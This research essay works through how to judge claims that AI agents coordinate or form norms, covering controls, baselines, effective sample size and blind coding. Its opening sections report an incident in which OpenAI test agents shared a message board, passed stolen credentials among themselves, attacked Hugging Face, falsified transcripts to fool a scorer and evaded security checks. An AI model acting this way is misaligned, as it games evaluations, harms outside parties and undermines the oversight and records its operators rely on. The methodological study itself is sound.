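OpenAI's own report gives them plenty of support. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. It detected the suspicious activity that led it to the Hugging Face attack only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. A security expert quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* compares the set-up to giving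 a race car its own keys, disabling its brakes and pointing it downhill.

Salvaggio argues that the phrase "rogue AI" hides the human decisions behind the incident. People gave the agents impossible tasks, removed safeguards and left them a way out. He overstates slightly when he writes that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms, since OpenAI says it disabled only some. But he is right that people made these choices and are responsible for them, whether or not the agents formed a group.

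The security failure explains how the agents could communicate and escape. It doesn't explain what they did with that opportunity, including whether they acted together. Rao proposes fixing OpenAI's security mistakes, then giving a large population of agents difficult, separate tasks and a safe place to exchange messages. If they organised themselves again, he argues, bad security would explain the escape but not why the agents organised.

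### "Swarm", "hive mind" and covered tracks

Grinbaum collected some of the words that journalists used within days of the investigation, including "swarm", "organized collective", "hierarchical quasi-government" and "hive mind". Agents and investigators had used some of this language themselves. One agent wrote "Wow huge distributed agent swarm" when it found the board, and the investigators used both "swarm" and "collective", often in quotation marks. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters wrote about a swarm of roughly 700 agents, which matched the agents' own description and the investigation's number. "Hive mind" is much harder to defend, given the vetoes, broken holds and mistaken identities.

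The claim that the agents hid what they were doing is partly true. Satter and Seetharaman wrote that in many cases the agents tried to cover their tracks, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) included the cover-up. Agents did work hard to alter their records, and they often tried to get around automated security checks. But whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, the reason was to fool the scorer. They found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. A reader of the headlines would probably picture agents plotting against OpenAI's staff. Whether the agents meant to fool the scorer or the staff matters for judging their aims, but less for judging the danger, because a falsified transcript can mislead a person even if the agent meant it for a machine.

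Axios also reported, accurately, that no agent told a human what was going on. The investigators' search found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. The investigators describe no agreement to stay silent, though the phrase "Nobody told the humans" suggests one.

An article can be careful even when its headline is lurid. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* attributes a psychiatric symptom to the agents in its title, but its opening summary explains that the check they feared did not exist and that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

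Grinbaum thinks that people need stories to understand a process this large, and that stories need a beginning. In the ancient Book of the Watchers, two hundred fallen angels become a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. He uses "Hermon moment" for the point at which people retell a gradual process as if it had started with a single founding act. The first message on the main board was only a request for help with a task, and another board already existed, but it is the obvious candidate for a founding act. Similarly, the agent that sent so many assignments was not the main coordinator of the attack, but anyone looking for a leader would pick it.

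According to Rao, a real similarity reminds observers of a familiar kind of story, and they then add details from the story that aren't in the evidence. We can observe that an agent spent its remaining budget on an experiment whose results could help only other agents. If we write that it sacrificed itself for its comrades, we add claims of loyalty and death that this observation doesn't support.

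### What experience with false alarms would have missed

Anyone who remembered Facebook's bots, Gibberlink and the Moltbook screenshots would have had good reason to dismiss the first excerpts from this incident. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Science fiction in the training text could explain why this sounds like a line from a film, and in several earlier cases the dramatic behavior was traced to a hidden person or an instruction in the prompt.

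A sceptic would have been wrong to assume that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been set up to cooperate. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the task did not instruct them to help each other. A reader who dismissed their excited messages as role-play would have missed stolen credentials passing from agent to agent and an attack on a real company.

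However, observers would have reached the right answer here by asking the same questions that exposed the earlier false alarms: what the prompts contained, whether the record was complete and whether messages changed what other agents did. Sceptics go wrong when they predict that every new case will have the same explanation as the last one.

### Telling a shared goal from parallel goals

Rao separates three kinds of independence that people tend to confuse. He thinks the agents clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. This seems right, and it leaves open whether they valued the group's success or only had similar problems.

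The existing transcripts could help show whether the agents shared a goal. Researchers could compare agents that still had a good chance of passing with agents that believed they had already failed. If both groups took equally large risks for others, that would be evidence of a shared goal. If only the second group took such risks, parallel goals and favours from agents with little left to lose would be enough to explain the behaviour.

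New experiments could better separate the explanations. In the incident, an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so nobody could see whether it would have kept helping once it needed nothing more. Researchers could let successful agents keep running and truthfully tell the agents that no scorer reads their transcripts. Agents with parallel goals should then submit their answers and leave, while a group with a wider aim should find a reason to continue. Rao suggests describing the other agents as competitors, or varying whether an agent believes that they are copies of itself. If agents helped copies but not strangers, they would not be serving the board as a whole.

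The incident itself nearly provided another test. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, and the attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by that morning. Work on the attack then fell sharply, which could mean that the remaining agents had no commitment of their own to it. But far fewer agents were left to do the work, and the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer, so even a group with a firmly shared goal might have given it up.

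## Controls and baselines that would support a claim

A pattern in a transcript is evidence of interaction only if it is more likely with interaction than without it. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the pattern should raise a reader's confidence that interaction produced it, and the reader can calculate the increase with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a reader finds a board where nearly every reply cites a source, and wonders whether the agents picked up the habit from one another. Before seeing the replies, the reader put the probability of such influence at 20%. Out of 100 boards, then, the agents influence one another in this way on 20, and the habit appears on 60% of those, or 12 boards. On the other 80, the messages make no difference, but the habit still appears on half, or 40 boards, because the owners asked for sources or the model tends to give them. Only 12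 of the 52 boards with the habit involve influence, so seeing the habit raises the probability from 20% to about 23%.

If the habit appeared on only 5% of the boards without influence, there would be 4 of those instead of 40. The probability would then be 12 out of 16, or 75%. In general:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (rate with interaction ÷ rate without interaction)

The ratio is 1.2 in the first case and 12 in the second, so the odds become 0.3 to 1 and 3 to 1. The posts on the reader's board could be identical in both cases. The cases differ only in how often the habit appears without interaction, and nobody can find that out by reading the board more closely.

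The calculation also works when the habit is missing. In the second case, 84 boards lack the habit and 8 of those involve influence, so a reader who found no habit should lower the probability to about 10%. It doesn't fall to zero because influence doesn't always produce the habit.

### What each control can rule out

Each control below estimates the rate without interaction or removes one reason for it to be high.

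| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | A person or a hidden instruction supplied the text | Whether the messages changed anything |
| No-interaction control | Each agent would have done the same alone | Which part of the interaction mattered |
| Shuffled partners or messages | Any messages would have had the same effect | Whether agents reacted to one another or to a shared event |
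| Neutral rewording | One phrase in the prompt produced the result | Instructions that every wording contains |
| Change of model | The pattern is one model's habit | Habits that many models share |
| Recognition test | Agents are repeating a known result | Whether an agent acts on what it recognises |
| Removing a leader or a rule | The pattern would continue without it | How the pattern started |

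A complete record includes every prompt, memory file, message and action, along with the exact model version. Researchers can use it to settle questions about human input, for which the timing of posts gives only indirect evidence. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) recommend documenting design choices layer by layer, from the underlying model to the persona, memory and rules of discussion. They worry that researchers could otherwise adjust these choices until they get the result they want.

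Removing the messages to create a no-interaction control can remove other things too. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) created groups of eight copies of a Qwen model, gave each copy a private brief about how to divide a budget, and had the copies talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets, and the researchers added up how far its scores moved on five traits. In the two scenarios tested, the total change averaged 1.68 and 1.63 points for copies that talked, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for copies that had the same briefs but no conversation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction.

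They also ran a more informative control, in which some copies spent the 30 rounds writing private reasoning about the budget, with as many model calls but no partner. These copies moved by 1.45 and 1.43 points, so writing alone reproduced about three-quarters of the difference. The remainder could easily be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39), though with only eight conversation runs and five solo writing runs in each scenario, the study could have missed a modest effect of having a partner. Someone who compared the conversing copies only with copies that did nothing would have credited conversation with a change that mostly comes from producing a lot of text.

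Researchers can also keep the messages and change who receives them. Instead of Oriel's posts, Pell might get posts from another run that are similar in length and tone but weren't written in reply to Pell. If Pell still starts citing sources, Oriel's replies weren't the reason. The substitute posts have to come from runs where the agents didn't cite sources, because Pell could otherwise copy the habit from them.

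Another option is to shuffle the data after the run. In the guessing game with a hidden total, Riedl swapped guesses among agents and also shifted each agent's sequence of guesses in time relative to the others. The time shift tests whether agents adjust in step, but it can mislead when agents share an input. If the archive goes offline and every agent stops citing sources at once, shifting their records will destroy the match between them, even though no agent was reacting to another.

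Testing several wordings of an instruction matters because the result from a single wording can be misleading. Liu and colleagues tested 26 wordings of each of several behavioural rules in a game where four agents could pay into a common fund and punish one another. For a rule expressing dislike of ending up with less than the others, half the wordings moved the outcome in the direction opposite to the researchers' prediction. Another rule, which told agents to contribute about what they expected others to contribute, raised the frequency of contributions by 12 percentage points when it came at the end of an agent's profile, but by only about 4 points near the beginning.

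By contrast, a rule to take whichever option left the agent with the most credits cut the share of decisions to contribute from 84.8% to about 6%, and all 26 wordings of the rule lowered it. This result is stable because every wording tells the agent what to do. A result that holds across wordings doesn't depend on one phrase, but it can still come from an instruction they all share.

Changing the model tests whether a pattern is specific to one model. Deck and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which groups choose a principle for distributing income before anyone knows what their own income will be. Groups of people and groups of agents both favoured raising total income while guaranteeing a minimum, but the agents were much more uniform. Both the choice of model and the language of the persona descriptions significantly affected the agents' judgements. A pattern that appears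 with several models is more convincing, but models learn from similar text, so even 15 of them can independently produce the same metaphor, such as comparing time to a river.

The comparison also fails if the model changes by accident. Zheng and colleagues disclose that their DeepSeek runs with conversation used a model listed as "deepseek-chat", while the matching runs without conversation used "deepseek-v4-flash". The provider's exact versions are no longer known, so any difference between those runs may come partly from the change of model.

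The recognition test comes from *The PIMMUR Principles*. In that audit, none of the studies of bargaining over a division passed, compared with 87.5% of the open-ended agent societies, though there were few of these. The audit also cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the expected effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Researchers could look for the same pattern in agents by comparing runs where the reasoning text names the experiment with runs where it doesn't. Because an agent might use what it knows without writing it down, it is also worth changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong.

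Interventions test what keeps a pattern going. Muralidharan and colleagues waited until contributions in their game had settled, then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the group's. When they did this after 20 rounds, the gap between newcomers and the rest almost closed within five more rounds, but when they did it after 10, some of the gap remained. They conclude that an older norm is more resilient. But the agents' prompts included summaries of earlier rounds, and a longer record of high contributions might lead any copy of the model to contribute a lot, whether or not it expects disapproval.

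When researchers remove a supposed leader such as Pell from the board, they also reduce the number of posts, so they should remove another agent, chosen at random, in separate runs for comparison. If citing fades only when Pell is removed, Pell was keeping it up. If citing continues in both cases, the agents may be holding one another to it, or each may be inclined to cite sources anyway. Only a control in which the agents don't interact can distinguish these two explanations.

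### Counting runs instead of agents

Suppose a simulation has 1,000 agents and 700 of them end up citing sources. That would be very strong evidence of a general tendency if each agent were an independent observation. But agents in one run read the same posts and often share a model, so their behaviour is correlated. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that they are worth:

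effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent agents in a run is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ measures how much more alike two agents from the same run are than two agents from different runs. With 1,000 agents and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number is about 10. It would still be about 10 with a million agents, because it can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Splitting the 1,000 agents into ten separate runs of 100 would raise the total effective number to about 92.

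Zheng and colleagues estimated this correlation at −0.079 to 0.129 in their main conditions. The highest value came from copies that never talked to one another, where 40 agents in five runs gave about as much information as 21 independent ones. With only five runs, a value that high could be due to chance. Still, these figures don't support the claim in the study's title that interaction is what breaks independence.

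A better reason to count runs is that one early accident can affect every member of an interacting group. If Pell happens to propose citing sources on the first day, every later post on the board may depend on that proposal. A new run lets the early events happen differently, which adding more agents to the same board doesn't do.

The choice of unit of analysis can change a conclusion. Zheng and colleagues compared copies that had briefs and conversations with copies that had neither. In one of the two scenarios, treating each agent as a separate observation gives a p-value of 0.002, while treating each run as one observation gives 0.0545, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They rightly lead with the analysis by run.

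When each run counts as one observation, a handful of runs can establish little. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Even if every run with interaction scores higher than every run without it, an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs in each condition, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

### Coding transcripts blind

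Software can check whether a reply contains a source, but someone has to read the reply to decide whether it objects to a breach. Readers, called coders, sort passages into categories, and researchers count the results. Coders who know which transcripts came from interacting agents may find more objections in them because they expect to.

Deleting the label isn't enough to hide the condition from coders, because agents that never received messages don't reply to anyone, and a coder can recognise their transcripts at once. Researchers can prevent this by presenting single messages in random order, without names or reply markers. They can also mix in control threads assembled from unrelated conversations and measure how much agreement coders find in them.

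Researchers need to fix the categories before anyone sees the results. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts coded transcripts from agent teams without knowing which model had produced them, how well the team had scored or what an AI coder had decided. Their guidelines defined each category, listed borderline cases and gave worked examples. The experts also had instructions not to conclude from a wrong final answer alone that an agent had made something up. Without that warning, a coder who knows that a team failed might search its transcript for an agent to blame.

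Researchers should have at least two people code the same material and should correct their agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people looked for 17 kinds of error in agents' records and agreed on 86.8% of decisions. But most kinds of error are absent from most records, so two coders who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree. Kappa was only 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

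Language models can label far more text than people can, but their errors may create a false group pattern or hide a real one. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared an AI's labels with a person's on 56 steps from eight agents' records in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*.

| Behaviour | Steps marked by the person | Steps marked by the AI coder | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 0.22 |
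| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Evaluating | 7 | 9 | −0.16 |
| Using memory | 13 | 0 | 0.00 |

In a small check, the AI coder that labelled 947,383 steps for the main study found planning twice as often as a person did and never found any use of memory. A study that relied on its labels might conclude that agents plan a great deal and never use memory. The two coders counted similar numbers of evaluating steps, but they agreed less often than chance about which steps those were. Only one person took part, so the check doesn't show which coder was right.

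AI coders match human labels more often when the categories are broad and the evidence is in one place. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models do when a user disagrees with them. Where two people agreed on a label, the AI coder usually matched them, but it matched them only 44.9% of the time on a four-way question about what became of the model's original claim. When the researchers reduced the question to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the match rose to 85.2%. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI coders agreed well with people about specific events, such as whether an agent had read a certain file. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to keep track of everything the agent did over a long log. Claims about groups often require that kind of judgement, since a norm is a pattern in what many agents do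 over many days.

Other biases are easier to reduce. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), AI coders tend to favour options that come earlier in a list and options with longer descriptions. Researchers can randomise the order and keep the descriptions about the same length.

These errors can easily reverse a finding. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. The most common mistake was missing a real effect, so AI coding can cause people to underread transcripts as well as overread them. Researchers could also often get the result they wanted by choosing the model and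 prompt, since at least one combination produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones made fewer errors, so current models may do better.

Baumann and colleagues found that 100 labels from people often protected against false positives better than 100,000 from a model, though a sample that small will miss many real effects. A sensible compromise is to have people code a random sample blind, check the AI coder against it, and settle the AI coder's model and prompt before comparing conditions. Muralidharan and colleagues followed part of this procedure. Two of them coded 52 messages, used eight as examples in the AI coder's prompt and tested it on the other 44. Including the eight examples in the test would have made the AI coder look more accurate than it was. Its agreement with the human labels, corrected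 for chance, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### A study of one claimed norm

Suppose researchers want to know whether agents on a board like Pell's form a norm of citing sources. They build a board where 12 agents answer questions from an archive for 30 simulated days. None of the prompts mentions sources. Looking up a source uses part of an agent's daily budget, so an agent could save effort by not citing one.

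Before comparing anything, they check that the habit can become more or less common. Liu and colleagues did this for a simulated neighbourhood where households could move away. When households could take any number of actions in each period, they mostly chatted, and only one of six trial runs included a decision to move. When each household had to choose one action, all six runs did. A study of segregation using the first version might have found nothing simply because hardly anyone moved. The board would be just as uninformative if lone agents always cited sources or were never able to.

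The researchers then write down their criterion for success, which is that at least 80% of replies in the last week of a run include a source that supports the answer. They run 20 boards with normal messages, 20 where each agent writes the same amount in private, and 20 where agents receive posts taken from boards without the habit. Each condition uses the same mix of several prompt wordings and at least two models. The researchers also ask fresh copies of each model to guess the study's purpose from the prompts.

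If 12 of the 20 normal boards succeed and only 1 of the 20 private-writing boards does, chance is a poor explanation (p is about 0.0004). The earlier calculation used these same rates, 60% and 5%, so they would also help a reader judge a similar board elsewhere. If 12 and 10 boards succeed instead, p is about 0.75, and chance could easily produce that difference. It would take nearly 400 runs in each condition to reliably distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 50%.

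| Claim | What the researchers examine | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions a rule | Posts, coded blind, with complete records | A person wrote the posts |
| Behaviour is regular | Replies across runs, wordings and models | Citing lasts in only a few runs or with one wording |
| Interaction caused the regularity | Normal messages, private writing and swapped posts | Citing is about as common in all three |
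| Members treat the rule as binding | Private expectations and responses to breaches | Objections make no difference to what agents do |
| The group does what its members could not | Errors in the archive, compared with separate agents and a vote at equal cost | The separate agents or the vote do as well |
| The group pursues an aim | What happens when the archive search breaks | The agents stop checking, or each finds the same solution alone |

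The fourth claim needs the most additional work. Asking about expectations can change behaviour, as it did in the study by Muralidharan and colleagues. The researchers can avoid this by saving a copy of each agent at a given moment, questioning the copy and discarding it. Zheng and colleagues questioned saved agents again in this way without continuing the agents' conversations.

To test whether objections matter, the researchers instruct one agent on each board not to cite sources for a day. On half of the boards the agent can see the others' objections, and on the other half the software hides them. If the objections influence the agent, it should resume citing sources sooner on the boards where it can see the objections.

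Counting objections alone could be badly misleading. When Liu and colleagues added a rule that made agents willing to punish others at their own expense, punishments rose from 6.7 to about 22 per run. The average contribution rose by 1.45 credits, but agents chose to contribute slightly less often. Even without the rule, 52% of punishments hit agents that were already contributing at least their group's average, and punished agents went on to contribute no more often than others did. A reader of those transcripts would have seen many punishments and could easily have assumed they were working.

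If a board passed the third test but failed the fourth, the agents would have learned a habit from one another without treating it as an obligation. That would still be emergence, and calling it a failed norm would understate the result.

### When nobody can rerun the record

Nobody can repeat the Hugging Face incident or Moltbook's first week. Some of the models may no longer be available, and a new population of agents would have a different history. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident count as one independent run, so we can't tell from their record how often the same set-up would lead to an attack.

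Investigators can still estimate how often some behaviors would have occurred without interaction. Without communication, agents would almost never use stolen passwords. For a vaguer pattern, such as agents adopting the word "collective", investigators could compare agents that had read the message board with agents on the same tasks that hadn't found it yet. The two groups may differ in other ways, since an agent that looks for a board is probably already stuck.

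Investigators may also be able to rerun a single step. If they have an agent's complete prompt and access to the same model, they can generate its next action many times with and without one message. If the agent joins an attack in 60 of 100 attempts with the message and 5 of 100 without it, the message clearly influenced that decision, even though nobody can replay the following week. Investigators can also form an explanation from half of the transcripts and test its predictions on the other half. This guards against reading too much into a few memorable passages, though both halves still come from one incident.

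People responsible for safety often can't wait for these controls, and they may reasonably act on evidence too weak for a scientific claim. Suppose there is a 23% chance that agents in a test are coordinating an attack that would cause $1 million of damage, which makes the expected loss $230,000. If pausing the test for a day costs $10,000 and would prevent the attack, pausing is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. But the same 23% chance wouldn't justify a researcher in announcing that the agents were coordinating, because the announcement would probably be wrong.

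The low threshold makes sense only if the response causes little disruption and is likely to work. A team that gets hundreds of false alarms a month can't stop everything each time, and permanently shutting down a useful service requires better evidence than pausing it for a day. The team may also need to answer a much narrower question than a scientist would. Knowing that agents are posting passwords on a message board is enough to justify blocking it, even if the team doesn't yet know whether the agents share a goal.

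A precaution isn't evidence for the claim that prompted it. The story that Facebook had shut down its negotiating bots helped convince people that the bots had been dangerous, and pausing a test could start a similar story. Before anyone wipes a server or replaces a model, the team should save the prompts, memory files and messages, since investigators will need them to find out whether the alarm was justified.
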